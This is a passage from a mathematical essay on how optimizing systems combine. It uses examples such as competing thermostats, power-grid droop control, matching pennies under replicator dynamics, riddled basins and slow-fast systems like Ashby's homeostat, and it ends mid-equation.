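The distinction explains some of the surprising cases. If one of the circling points stays fixed at the centre and ε exceeds 1, its pull brings the other to the centre too. If a Turing cell's neighbour is fixed at (1, 1), a typical disturbance to the cell grows at a rate of about 1.8, so the cell does not return to (1, 1). But the distinction does not explain the cells with three variables. Next to a neighbour fixed at zero, such a cell returns to zero after small disturbances for ε up to about 1.30,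 twice the threshold for the pair. At ε = 1, each cell is therefore stable alone and next to a neighbour fixed at zero, but the two together oscillate.

The following table uses the second meaning. A part "converges" if it reaches its target from every starting state while any neighbour stays at its own target. The whole converges if the pair reaches both targets from every joint starting state.

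| Kind of joining | If both parts converge, does the whole? | If the whole converges, do both parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | yes | yes |
| Driven | only from some region around the target | yes |
| Coupled | not necessarily | not necessarily |

For driven pairs, the example with product threshold 2 shows why the first answer is limited. The second answer is yes because the driver moves as it would alone. If the driver starts at its target, it stays there, and the joint motion is then the driven part's own motion. This argument fails when the coupling runs in both directions, because x can push y off its target. The counterexamples in the last row are the pair that grows without limit and the runaway pair.

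The inference from parts to whole remains invalid even with more premises about the parts alone. Smale's cells are identical, each on its own has a single target that attracts every state, and both can rest at their targets together, yet they oscillate when coupled. The inference is valid if the parts and the coupling all reduce the same measure of distance, which is a condition on the coupling as well as the parts.

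If a coupled linear system converges, at least one of its parts must contract volumes in its own state space when its neighbour is held fixed. This is because volumes in the whole system's state space shrink as it converges, and the rate at which they shrink is the sum of the parts' own rates. In the runaway pair, x expands at rate 1 and y contracts at rate 3, so areas contract at rate 2. If each part has only one variable, they cannot both run away, but knowing that the whole converges isn't enough to tell which part, if either, does.

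## Systems with competing targets

Two parts can also push the same variable toward different values, so that at most one of them can reach its target. Their effects on the shared variable add, as in Libkind's model of rabbits and foxes. Sometimes the combined system behaves like a single optimizing system with a target that neither part has. In other cases the system cycles, one part overpowers the other, or another variable grows without limit while the shared one appears steady.

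### Two thermostats in one room

Suppose a room has two thermostats with their dials at 18 and 24 °C, and each device can both heat and cool. For every degree of error, the first changes the temperature by 1 degree per hour and the second by 2. If the room exchanges no other heat, its temperature T obeys

T′ = (18 − T) + 2(24 − T) = 3(22 − T).

The right-hand side describes a single thermostat of strength 3 set to 22. In general, two thermostats with strengths k₁ and k₂ and settings s₁ and s₂ act like one thermostat of strength k₁ + k₂ set to the weighted average (k₁s₁ + k₂s₂)/(k₁ + k₂).

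The pair is a better optimizing system than either thermostat alone. It closes 90 percent of the distance to its resting temperature in about 0.8 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for the first thermostat alone and 1.2 for the second. It also resists disturbances better. If an open window removes 3 degrees per hour, the pair ends up 1 degree below its resting temperature, while the first thermostat alone would end up 3 degrees below its own and the second 1.5 degrees.

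But both thermostats miss their targets. At 22 degrees, the first keeps cooling the room at 4 degrees per hour and the second keeps heating it at the same rate. This room would stay at 22 with both devices off, so the temperature record doesn't show the wasted energy.

Different settings alone don't cause this. If both devices could only heat, the first would switch off above 18 degrees, and the second would heat the room to 24.

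### When the thermostats accumulate error

A thermostat that responds only to the present error never quite makes up for an open window. Engineers therefore often add a term that accumulates past error and keeps growing until the error is gone. Let u₁ and u₂ be the accumulated terms:

u₁′ = 18 − T,  u₂′ = 24 − T,  T′ = 3(22 − T) + u₁ + u₂.

Either thermostat alone would now bring the room exactly to its own setting, even with the window open, but together they bring it to 21 degrees. The sum u₁ + u₂ changes at the rate 42 − 2T, so it can stop changing only when T is 21. For the temperature to stay there, the sum must equal −3 to balance the other terms. The room reaches this state from any starting point.

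The room now settles at 21 instead of 22 because both devices accumulate error at the same rate, and 21 is the midpoint of their targets, 18 and 24. If the second device accumulated error twice as fast as the first, the room would settle at 22 again. The strengths 1 and 2 now affect only how the room reaches its final temperature.

The difference u₂ − u₁ grows at 6 units per hour regardless of the temperature. If both terms start at zero, then once the room has settled, the second device heats at about 4.5 + 3t degrees per hour, where t is the time in hours, and the first cools at the same rate. The room stays at 21 degrees while each device works at about 34.5 degrees per hour after 10 hours and about 304.5 after 100 hours.

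Whether this is an optimizing system depends on which variables we count. The temperature and the sum u₁ + u₂ form a complete system, because neither depends on the difference, and this smaller system has a single resting point that attracts every state. If we also include the difference, no bounded set of states attracts anything, because every trajectory eventually leaves every bounded set. One could follow Kosoy and leave the difference free, taking as the target all states with T = 21 and u₁ + u₂ = −3. The full system would then count as optimizing, but this treats the individual efforts as irrelevant, and they probably matter to whoever pays for the power.

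Real devices have a maximum output. Suppose the first can cool the room by up to 20 degrees per hour, the second can heat it by up to 30, and each accumulated term stops growing at its device's limit. After about five hours the first device reaches its maximum. The second then only has to offset a constant 20 degrees per hour, so it brings the room to its own target of 24 degrees and holds it there. To do so, it must keep heating at 20 degrees per hour for as long as the first device runs.

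If both devices have a maximum output of 20, they reach it at the same time. Their outputs then cancel, and between 18 and 24 degrees nothing brings the temperature back after a disturbance. If visitors warm the room from 21 to 23 degrees, it stays at 23. The two devices at full power control the temperature less well than one device would at a fraction of its power.

### Collective control

*Perceptual control theory*, a psychological theory founded by William Powers, holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values, much as a thermostat keeps a room close to its setting. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, use it to describe conflict within a person. This conflict occurs when two higher-level control systems send different reference values to the same lower-level system, as when someone tries to be both steadfast and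 accommodating. The lower system settles on a "virtual reference signal" and matches it without difficulty, but both higher systems are left with a chronic error, and each may continually increase its effort against the other.

Powers and colleagues also argue that conflict gets worse as control gets better, because more precise controllers clash over smaller disagreements. The thermostats bear this out. Without accumulation, each spends

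(s₂ − s₁) · k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂)

at rest, which is 4 for the original pair. If both devices were ten times as strong, each would spend 40, or they would spend 4 over a disagreement of only 0.6 degrees. Powers and colleagues go on to suggest that unresolved conflict may be one of the main causes of psychological problems. That is a claim about people, and the algebra can't support it.

Taylor's *Powers of Perceptual Control* describes a 1993 demonstration by the sociologist Kent McClelland in which two controllers with different reference values acted on one variable. As with the thermostats, an observer who pushed on the variable would have found it defended as if by a single controller, whose strength was the sum of the two strengths and whose reference value was the average of the two references, weighted by strength. McClelland called this *collective control*. Because the demonstration's controllers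 accumulated error, the conflict escalated until the weaker one reached its maximum output. The other then controlled the variable as though the weaker one were absent.

An observer therefore can't distinguish two opposed controllers from one by pushing on the variable, but could by turning one dial. The apparent goal may even involve a quantity that neither controller perceives. In Taylor's example, one person controls x + y and another, seeing the same object from a slightly different angle, controls 1.2x + 0.8y. If both act on y with equal strength, their combined effect depends only on 1.1x + 0.9y. An observer would wrongly conclude that someone is controlling that quantity.

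When many controllers share a reference value, an outlier has little influence. Busseniers (2015), in *Is external control important for internal control?*, summarizes McClelland's view that social power is a matter of alignment, since it is hard to do something different when many people act toward the same goal. If ten thermostats are set to 24 degrees and one of equal strength is set to 18, the room settles at about 23.5. The lone thermostat's output is ten times that of each of the others, but it lowers the temperature by only about half a degree.

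In *Conflict, Belief, Standards* (1993), a mailing-list exchange among control theorists printed in the newsletter Closed Loop, the psychologist Richard Marken argued that a much stronger party gets its way and that only roughly equal parties lose control. Whether the stronger party fully gets its way depends on the kind of controller. A thermostat that doesn't accumulate error still misses its setting of 24 by 0.06 degrees when it is a hundred times as strong as its rival. If it accumulates error and its rival is at its limit, it reaches its setting exactly.

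Marken proposed giving everyone enough independent variables to control, rather than getting them to agree on standards. In the two adjoining rooms from an earlier section, each thermostat had its own temperature to control, so the difference between their settings did little harm. If the thermostats shared a room, they would both be controlling the same temperature, which can't match two different targets at once.

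*Cycles of Conflict* (McClelland, 2014) applies perceptual control theory to violent conflict and models computationally how it develops over time. The model was a response to the sociologist Randall Collins, whose theory of escalation relies on positive feedback loops but doesn't specify them mathematically. Escalation can also occur without positive feedback, as with the thermostats. Each device only corrects its own error, and the difference between their efforts grows at a constant rate because the errors never go away. With positive feedback, the growth would accelerate, so a record of the two sides' efforts might help distinguish these explanations.

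### How generators share a grid

Electrical engineers face the two-thermostat problem whenever several generators supply one grid. The generators turn in step, so they share one frequency (50 hertz in Europe). Each has a governor that raises its power when the frequency falls. If each governor adjusted power based on its own accumulated frequency error, and one instrument read slightly higher than another, the two governors would in effect have different targets. One generator would drift toward full power and the other toward none.

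*Droop control* prevents this by removing the accumulation. Each generator's power falls in proportion as the frequency rises:

P = K(f₀ − f),

where f is the frequency, f₀ is the frequency at which the generator supplies no power, and K is its strength. Take two generators with K = 40 megawatts per hertz and f₀ = 51.25 hertz, which together supply 100 megawatts. Each supplies 50, and the frequency is exactly 50 hertz. If one setting is 0.1 hertz too high, the frequency rises to 50.05 and the generators supply 52 and 48 megawatts. The mismatch causes a small, permanent difference instead of a growing one.

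In exchange, the frequency varies with the load. If customers draw 120 megawatts, it falls to 49.75 hertz. Grid operators correct this with a slower controller that accumulates the frequency error and coordinates changes to the generators' settings. Because no other controller accumulates error, these corrections don't escalate.

The same remedy would work in the room. If only the second thermostat accumulates error, the room goes to 24 degrees and the two efforts level off at 6 degrees per hour. Alternatively, both thermostats could accumulate error with a leak, so that each accumulated term decays by a fixed fraction per hour. With a leak of 10 percent per hour, the efforts level off at about 34, and with a leak of 1 percent, at about 300. In both cases the full state has a resting point that attracts everything, although with a very small leak the efforts would appear for a long time to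 be growing without limit.

### Matching pennies

The thermostats could settle at a temperature between their targets because their effects balanced there and the pair moved toward it. The game of matching pennies also has a balance point, but the players don't move toward it.

Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins agree, and loses a point if they differ. Let x be the matcher's probability of showing heads and y the opponent's. Under *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of adaptation, a player shifts toward an option at a rate proportional to its advantage over the alternative. This gives

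x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 2),  y′ = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x).

If the opponent is fixed at y = 0.6, x rises to 1 from any starting value above 0. If the matcher is fixed at x = 0.6, y falls to 0 from any starting value below 1. Each player is therefore an optimizing system when its opponent is fixed and biased, and its target is the best reply. A player has no target when its opponent is fixed at ½, because both options have the same expected payoff and its mixture never changes.

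When both adapt, the product

x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

never changes. The pair moves round a closed loop on which the product has its initial value. From x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, for instance, the opponent turns toward tails, the matcher follows, the opponent turns back toward heads, and both probabilities keep swinging between 0.2 and 0.8. The loops are nested around the point (½, ½), and none attracts its neighbours. Apart from the empty set, the only attractor is the whole square of possible states, so the pair is not an optimizing system, even if loops count as targets.

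The point (½, ½) is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Over one complete loop, x and y each average exactly ½. If the description tracks each player's average over the whole game so far, the pair of averages does converge to the equilibrium from every start in the interior. As with the thermostats, the choice of variables matters, though here the averages hide motion rather than effort.

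*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) notes that many standard learning rules fail to converge even in zero-sum games such as this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss, although several modified rules do converge. Sometimes a small change to the rule is enough. Near (½, ½), the equations reduce to motion round a circle. If both players instead move in separate steps of 0.1 in the direction the equations give, each step takes them about 0.5 percent further from the centre. In the extra-gradient method, the players first calculate where this step would take them, then move from their original position in the direction the equations give at the calculated point. Each step then brings them about 0.5 percent closer to the centre. The circling therefore depends on how the players adapt, not just on their conflict of interest.

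### No dynamics works in every game

A better rule can lead to equilibrium in matching pennies, but Milionis and colleagues prove that no rule in a broad class leads to Nash equilibria in every game. The class contains every rule that determines the players' next strategies from their present ones, without chance or memory, provided that small changes in the present strategies have small effects at any fixed later time. The players need not act separately or try to increase their payoffs, so the theorem also covers a central planner who updates both players' strategies at once.

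Whether a game's dynamics converge to its Nash equilibria depends on what "converges" means. Milionis and colleagues require the Nash equilibria to be exactly the recurrent states, in the sense defined earlier, which allows arbitrarily small nudges. Replicator dynamics fails this test in matching pennies, where every state is recurrent but only one is a Nash equilibrium. A weaker test, requiring only that the resting points be exactly the Nash equilibria, would let it pass, at least in the interior of the square, even though play that starts away from the equilibrium circles forever.

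The proof uses a game with three strategies for each player, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row plays B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row plays C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

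Six cells are Nash equilibria: AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA, with the row player's strategy written first. Each cell differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's strategy. That player gets the same payoff from both strategies, and the other player gains nothing by responding to any mixture of the two, so every such mixture is also an equilibrium. Together, the cells and mixtures form a closed, six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies.

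No rule can make this loop the entire recurrent set. If one did, the loop would be the largest attractor, and the whole strategy space would shrink to it. But the strategy space has no hole, a neighbourhood of the loop has a hole through the middle, and continuous motion can't turn one into the other. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the *Conley index*, an algebraic record of the holes in a region around an attractor. If an attractor draws in the entire space, its index must match that of the space, and here the two differ. Some states must therefore stay away from the loop.

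The disc from the first section illustrates the obstacle. A point there approaches the circle r = 1 from everywhere except the exact centre, and no continuous law of motion on the disc could remove every such exception. Likewise, the theorem rules out reaching equilibria from every starting state, but it doesn't imply that many starting states fail. The proof doesn't exclude a rule under which the failing states have zero total volume, and such a system would be an excellent optimizing system by Flint's definition. The impossibility comes from the shape of the target set, so it would hold even if the players fully cooperated.

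For any nondegenerate game, whose equilibria are separate points, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that passes their test. The rule moves the players straight toward one equilibrium chosen in advance, at a speed proportional to their total possible gain from switching to best replies. The speed is zero at every equilibrium and nowhere else. However, someone has to find the chosen equilibrium first, and there is no known efficient way to do that in general. Even if there were, the construction would tell us little about joining optimizing systems, because the players only follow a path to an equilibrium that has already been found.

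Allowing approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching, doesn't help with the Kohlberg–Mertens game, because the loop becomes thicker but keeps its hole. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues found numerically that the failure persists for ε up to about 0.09. It also persists under small changes to all 18 payoffs. The problem for approximate equilibria therefore affects a set of games with positive volume, unlike the exact theorem, which needs degenerate games that have zero volume.

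The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance. Milionis and colleagues mention a rule by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that almost certainly reaches approximate equilibria, even though each player decides separately.

### When the starting state decides

In some contests one side always wins, but which side it is depends on the start. Suppose that two species compete for a habitat, and let x and y be their numbers as fractions of what the habitat can support:

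x′ = x(1 − x − 2y),  y′ = y(1 − y − 2x).

Alone, each species approaches 1 from any positive start. They can't both stay at 1, because each would then shrink. They can both stay at ⅓, but this equilibrium is unstable. If x starts slightly larger than y, the first species approaches 1 and the second dies out, and if y starts larger, the reverse happens. If each species hindered the other half as much as itself instead of twice as much, both would approach ⅔ from any positive start, which is again a compromise.

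Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are attractors of the joint system, and each draws in half of the starting states. The looser target "one species has taken over" draws in every starting state except those with x = y, which include the empty habitat. Each species reaches its own target from half of the joint states, but the two never both reach their targets from the same state.

A smaller initial lead delays the outcome but does not change the winner. Near (⅓, ⅓), halving the lead adds about 2 units of time. Measuring x − y only to within 0.01 leaves the winner uncertain for about 2 percent of the starting states in the unit square, and halving the measurement error halves this percentage. If the starting state is not on the diagonal, a small enough disturbance never changes the winner.

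### Riddled basins

In some systems with competing targets, even an arbitrarily small disturbance can keep the system from reaching the target it was heading for. In 1992 James Alexander, James Yorke and two co-workers introduced the term *riddled basin* for a basin of positive volume in which every neighborhood of every state contains a positive volume of states that end up elsewhere.

The following example has a contested quantity y that one side pulls down toward 0 and the other pulls up. A third variable x, between 0 and 1, determines which side acts at each step:

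- If x is below ½, y doubles. Otherwise y falls to a quarter of its value.
- Then x doubles and loses its whole-number part, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6.
- If y reaches 1, the upward side has won, and y moves to 2 and stays there.

Each step removes the first digit after the point in the binary expansion of x, then doubles y if that digit is 0 or quarters y if it is 1. For a randomly chosen x, the digits behave like coin tosses, and y tends to fall because one quartering undoes two doublings.

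Let p be the chance that y ever gets to twice its present value. Half the time it does so at once. The other half, it falls to a quarter and has to double three times, so

p = ½ + ½p³.

The relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If y starts at 1/1,024, it has to double ten times to reach 1, which happens with probability 0.618¹⁰, or about 0.8 percent. The downward side therefore wins from about 99.2 percent of the starting values of x.

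But every start from which the downward side wins has starts arbitrarily close to it from which the upward side wins. Changing x only after its fiftieth binary digit alters it by less than 10⁻¹⁵, and some of these changes give x enough zeros in a row to carry y up to 1, whatever y was after fifty steps. The same is true of changes after the thousandth digit. The downward side's basin is therefore riddled. The upward side's basin is not, because y reaches 1 after using only finitely many digits of x, and a small enough change to x leaves those digits the same.

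A single tiny disturbance rarely changes the winner. After fifty steps, y has typically fallen to about 2⁻³⁵, and its chance of climbing back to 1 from there is about 5 in 100 million. But if continual noise keeps y from falling below about one millionth, the upward side eventually wins, because y has a roughly 7 in 100,000 chance of reaching 1 each time it starts from that level, and this repeats indefinitely.

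The downward side's target would score 99.2 percent on a measure such as basin stability, but the set y = 0 is not an attractor by the definition used here, because every region around it contains states that escape. The example also limits Kosoy's argument that Flint's clause about perturbations is redundant. With a riddled basin, even an arbitrarily small disturbance can push the system out of it, so a system can converge from almost all starting states without being robust to perturbation.

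Riddled basins require y to stay at exactly 0 once it is there. Two identical chaotic systems can meet this condition naturally if y is the difference between their states and the coupling vanishes when the states are equal. The parts of real devices are never quite identical, so exact riddling is an idealization, but the outcome in a nearly riddled basin can be just as hard to predict in practice.

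### Five outcomes of competition

The last column applies Flint's definition to the joint system.

| Outcome | Example | Where the joint system ends | Do the parts reach their targets? | Is the whole optimizing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | thermostats without accumulation | 22 °C, with constant opposed efforts | neither | yes |
| Victory | accumulating thermostats with unequal limits; competing species | at one part's target | one | yes, though the start may decide which target |
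| Deadlock | accumulating thermostats with equal limits | anywhere from 18 to 24 °C, both at full power | neither | only toward the range, not toward any temperature in it |
| Cycling | matching pennies under replicator dynamics | on a loop that depends on the start | neither | no, unless one counts only average play |
| Escalation | accumulating thermostats without limits | 21 °C, with efforts that grow forever | neither | yes for temperature, no if the target must also bound the efforts |

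## Optimizing systems nested inside others

One optimizing system can be inside another in three senses. A small target can lie inside a larger target of the same system. A part can belong to a whole, as a cell belongs to a tree. And a fast system can run under conditions that a slow system keeps changing, as a room's temperature follows a thermostat dial that someone occasionally turns. The inner and outer systems can conflict in the last two cases, but not in the first.

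### Targets inside targets

In the attractor lattice of x′ = x − x³, the point {1} lies inside the pair {−1, 1}, which lies inside the interval [−1, 1]. A state that starts at 0.3 converges to 1, which belongs to all three attractors, so the system has no single target.

The target is unique only once the basin is fixed. Kalies and Wehbe match each attractor with a *dual repeller*, the set of starting states that never approach it, and the basin contains all other states. A larger attractor has a smaller dual repeller and therefore a larger basin, so no two attractors share a basin. Suppose an attractor A lies inside an attractor B and has the same basin. Every state in B would then be in A's basin, so the motion would bring all of B toward A. But the motion maps B onto itself, so B cannot shrink, and A and B must be the same set.

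Flint's definition requires a small target and a large basin, but these two requirements always conflict among the nested targets of one system. For example, the same ball can be correctly described as heading for the bottom of a valley or for the left-hand dip within it. The second description is more precise, but it is true from fewer starting places.

There may not even be a smallest target around a given state. Take

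x′ = x² sin(π/x)

on [−1, 1], with the velocity at 0 set to 0. The resting points at ±½, ±¼, ±⅙ and so on are stable, and those at ±1, ±⅓, ±⅕ and so on are unstable. The interval from −½ to ½ is an attractor, and so are the intervals from −¼ to ¼, from −⅙ to ⅙, and so on without end. The only state they all share is 0. But {0} is not an attractor, because states near 0 settle at other resting points nearby.

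These targets do not conflict, however long the chain, because any state in a smaller target is also in every larger one.

### Parts inside wholes

A cell in a tree is nested differently. The tree's target is a set of states of the tree, and the cell's target is a set of states of the cell, so neither can contain the other. One can still compare them using the *projection* of the tree's target onto the cell, which is the set of cell states that occur somewhere in the tree's target. The tree and the cell conflict if this projection contains no state from the cell's own target.

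The worker in Flint's building crew usually faces no such conflict. The crew's target is a finished house, which puts almost no constraint on the worker, who may be tired or rested, on the site or at home. A tree's target constrains some of its cells more. The vessels that carry water up the trunk are made of the walls of dead cells, so if a cell's target is to stay alive, many cells must miss their target for the tree to be full-grown.

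Kalies and Wehbe prove that, in a driven pair, the projection of a joint attractor onto the driver is always one of the driver's own attractors, so the whole cannot give the driver a new target. It can give the driven part one. In the earlier pair with the joint target (−1.16, −0.4), the driver y ends at −0.4, as it would alone, but x ends at −1.16, which is not one of its targets when the input is 0. So a whole can give a part a new target only if the rest of the whole acts on that part.

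### Conflict between levels in biology

Several writers on biology interpret goals as attractors, or as something close to them, but they disagree about how the levels relate. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the cybernetician Francis Heylighen interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, which takes a continuing supply of energy to maintain. A heated room in winter fits this definition, unlike a ball at the bottom of a valley. The definition is narrower than Flint's, and the equation of motion alone can't show whether a system meets it, since x′ = −x describes both a heated room and a marble settling in syrup.

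Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, apply a similar idea to networks of chemical reactions. Each chemical's goal is to remain in existence. The reactions that use it up are perturbations, and the reactions that produce it are actions. These goals often conflict, because making one chemical uses up another. Consider three reactions:

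a → b,  b → c,  c → b.

Nothing produces a, so it disappears, while b and c keep turning into each other. If each b turns into c twice as fast as each c turns into b, the mixture settles at one third b and two thirds c. Together, b and c form a *self-maintaining* set, meaning that all of its reactions can keep running without reducing the amount of any member.

Busseniers and colleagues conclude that a system usually creates coherence between its goals, so that they support one another. In the example, this is true of b and c, but the network reached its target by losing a, which was also part of it. A lasting system and its parts fit together partly because the parts that did not fit are gone.

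In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Richard Watson argues that a system needs agency to deal with conflict. He measures a system's agency by how well it resolves the frustrations between its parts, and argues that this requires delayed gratification, which means passing through a worse state to reach a better one.

In a simple example, a system has four parts, each either + or −. Parts 1 and 2 prefer to match each other, with weight 3, and so do parts 3 and 4. Parts 1 and 2 also each prefer to match parts 3 and 4, and vice versa, with weight 1. The system's score adds the weight for each pair of parts that match and subtracts the weight for each pair that don't. In the state + + − −, the score is 6 − 4 = 2. No part gains by switching alone, so if each part switches only when it gains, the system stays there. If part 3 switches anyway, the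 score drops to 0, but part 4 then gains by switching too, which raises the score to 10. In Watson's sense, a whole has more agency than its parts if it takes this route more often than they would by pursuing their own gains.

Watson's measure uses the score, which Flint's definition leaves out. Both + + − − and + + + + are attractors of the four parts, and neither contains the other, so their ranking comes from the score rather than from the attractor lattice.

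In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, Daniel McShea (2016) starts from the larger system, a field that surrounds a smaller entity and directs it while leaving it partly free to wander under local forces. McShea argues that goal-directed behaviour arises at intermediate levels of freedom and direction, when the two are in delicate balance, which implies that having goals requires some tension between levels.

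A field of adjustable strength k makes the difference from Flint clear. Let the field pull toward 0 on a part that has its own targets at 1 and −1:

x′ = x − x³ − kx.

At k = 0.5 the part settles at about 0.71 or −0.71, between its own targets and the field's. From k = 1 upward, 0 is the only target. At k = 5 the part returns to 0 quickly from any starting point, so by Flint's definition it is a better optimizing system than it was at k = 0.5. If McShea is right that too much direction destroys goal-directedness, then convergence is not sufficient for goal-directedness.

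*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* argues that an entity that can maintain and reproduce itself only in a specific place within a larger unit is a poor candidate for goal-directedness, and that attributing the larger unit's goal to it mistakes the part for the whole. By this criterion, most cells of a tree have no goals that could conflict with the tree's. But this criterion tests for independence, whereas Flint's definition requires only that the part converges under the conditions the whole provides. A thermostat, for example, does nothing on a shelf but meets Flint's definition once someone connects it to a room.

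### A fast system steered by a slow one

Busseniers and colleagues mention that one mechanism can set the reference value toward which another one regulates. If the reference value moves slowly, one would expect the regulated quantity to follow it closely. Kalies and Wehbe prove a general result of this kind for driven pairs

x′ = f(x, y),  y′ = εg(y),

where a small ε makes y slow. The theorem needs two ingredients:

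- **A slow attractor.** Let A be an attractor of y.
- **A choice of fast attractor over it.** For each y in some neighbourhood of A, choose an attractor σ(y) that x would have if y stayed fixed at that value. The choice must vary continuously, which means that for all nearby values of y, one and the same region of x-values shrinks to the chosen attractor.

If ε is small enough, the joint system has an attractor in which y ranges over exactly A and x stays in the chosen regions. How small ε must be depends on the system and the regions.

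The proof covers A with finitely many patches of y-values, each with a single region that traps x. When y is held fixed, x moves into the region for its patch. Where two patches overlap, both regions shrink to the same σ(y), so x can pass from one to the other. This still holds when y drifts slowly enough, because attracting neighbourhoods remain attracting under small changes to the motion. A state on the outer edge of the patches would stay there if y were fixed, but the slow motion carries it inward because A is an attractor.

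Continuity is a real restriction even when the fast system looks the same for every y. In an example that Kalies and Wehbe take from earlier work, the fast system has two targets at opposite ends of a line through the origin, and the slow system turns the line. A half turn returns the line to its starting position and completes one circuit of the slow system, but it swaps the two ends. A state that follows one end therefore takes two circuits to return to where it began, and it is impossible to choose one end continuously around the whole circuit. The fast system has five attractors for each fixed direction of the line, but the joint system has only three: the empty set, both ends together, and the largest attractor.

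### How a slow system can remove a target

The familiar system with a slowly drifting input,

x′ = x − x³ + y,

shows how an outer system can override an inner one. For a fixed y, x rests where x³ − x = y. The curve x³ − x turns back at x = ±1/√3, where its value is ∓2/(3√3), or about ∓0.385. As long as y is between −0.385 and 0.385, x has two targets with an unstable resting point between them. As y rises, the lower target and the unstable point approach each other, and at 0.385 they meet and disappear.

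| y | Lower target | Unstable resting point | Upper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 |

Suppose that x starts at −1 while y drifts slowly upward from 0. If y stops at 0.3, x ends at −0.79, still at its lower target. If y continues to 0.5, x stays close to the lower target until that target vanishes, then jumps to about 1.19 without any direct disturbance to x.

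When y returns to 0, x settles at 1, because the slow system has moved x from the basin of −1 into the basin of 1. x returns to −1 only if y falls below −0.385. Engineers call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*.

It also complicates Flint's scale of retargetability, which measures how small a change can give a system a new target. Raising y by 0.01 moves the target by only 0.005 when y is 0 and x is −1, but removes the target when y is 0.38.

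The speed of the slow system also matters. If y rises by 0.001 per unit of time, x doesn't leave until y is about 0.40. If y jumps to 0.4 but drops back to 0 within a few units of time, x returns to −1, because it needs about 17 units to get across when y is 0.4.

Kalies and Wehbe study a version in which the input swings between −1 and 1. When it swings slowly, x jumps from one side to the other and back in every cycle, and the pair settles into a single large loop. When each swing takes one unit of time, the input reverses before x can cross, and the pair has two stable loops, one with x near 1 and one with x near −1. So a slow outer system can dislodge an inner system even when a faster one of the same strength cannot.

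In both cases, the region from −1.5 to 1.5 traps x for every value of the input. Kalies and Wehbe show that when one region is trapping for all inputs, the joint system has an attractor there at any speed. But that attractor may contain others, and their number depends on the speed.

### Targets that exist for a while

A fast target can also fail to become a target of the whole because the slow system does not stay where the target exists. In another example of Kalies and Wehbe,

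x′ = −x((x − 1)² + y² − ½),  y′ = εy(1 − y²).

If y is fixed at 0.5, x has two targets, 0 and 1.5. If y is fixed above about 0.71, only 0 remains. Since y moves toward 1 from any positive start, x ends at 0 from every state with y > 0. The joint system therefore has no target that corresponds to 1.5, no matter how slowly y moves. But with ε = 0.01, y takes about 55 units of time to get from 0.5 to 0.71, and during that time x stays near its upper target and returns to it after small disturbances.

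Many ordinary goals may be like this. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe an organism's goals as transient attractors, nested in a network of means and ends that serves the organism's self-maintenance. Thirst makes the kitchen tap a target, and drinking removes both the thirst and the target. The tap is an attractor only of a fast part of the organism, while a slow part, the thirst, stays roughly constant. Flint's suggestion to require convergence only up to a finite time would let such goals count.

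### Slow parts that yield to the fast one

The slow part can also respond to the fast one. In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) study networks whose connections slowly give way under stress, like springs that stretch. Occasional disturbances throw the network into new states, and after each one it quickly relaxes to a locally good arrangement. While it rests there, its connections yield slightly in a way that suits that arrangement. Over many disturbances, the network tends to settle into better and better arrangements, although nothing outside it rewards the good ones. This mechanism shows how a whole could acquire the agency that Watson, a co-author, describes.

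*Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) describes the same effect in a Hopfield network, a set of simple units with adjustable connections. As the connections change, some basins grow as others shrink. Eventually the network settles into a single low-energy attractor from every starting state, even if it had never reached that attractor before.

One variable is enough to show how basins can grow in this way. Add a small constant advantage for the upper target:

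x′ = x − x³ + y + 0.05.

Suppose y starts at 0 and x is repeatedly reset to a random value between −1 and 1. Each time x settles at the upper target, y increases by 0.0001, and each time x settles at the lower one, y decreases by the same amount. At first x settles at the upper target after 52.5 percent of resets. This slight majority makes y rise slowly, which enlarges the upper basin and so increases the majority. After about 19,500 resets the total push reaches 0.385, the lower target disappears, and x goes to the upper target every time.

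This process favours the target with the wider basin, which is not necessarily the better one. In the example, the better target does have the wider basin, because the push of 0.05 widens the upper target's basin and lowers its energy. Networks can do more because each connection records a relation between two units. Many mediocre arrangements may get some of these relations right, and together the connections can favour a good arrangement the network has not yet found. A single y can store only an average, like the bed of clay that Buckley and colleagues use as a contrast.

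### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby's homeostat, built in 1948, is an early machine in which a slow part changes the conditions for a fast one. The fast part is four magnetic needles, each of which sends a current that pushes on the others. The slow part is a relay and four stepping switches, which set how strongly and in which direction the needles affect one another. Each switch has 25 positions and the relay has two, so the slow part has 2 × 25⁴ = 781,250 states.

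When the needles are near the centre, the relay is off and the switches stay where they are. When a needle strays too far, the relay turns on and the switches keep stepping, whatever their position. Each step gives the needles a new law of motion. The needles may well reach an equilibrium at the end of their scale, but the next step destroys it. In the language of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the switches, which are the slow part, veto every equilibrium of the needles except those near the centre. The theorem about driven pairs doesn't cover this machine, because the needles also act on the switches.

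A version with two needles makes it possible to count. Let

x′ = −x + ay,  y′ = −y + bx,

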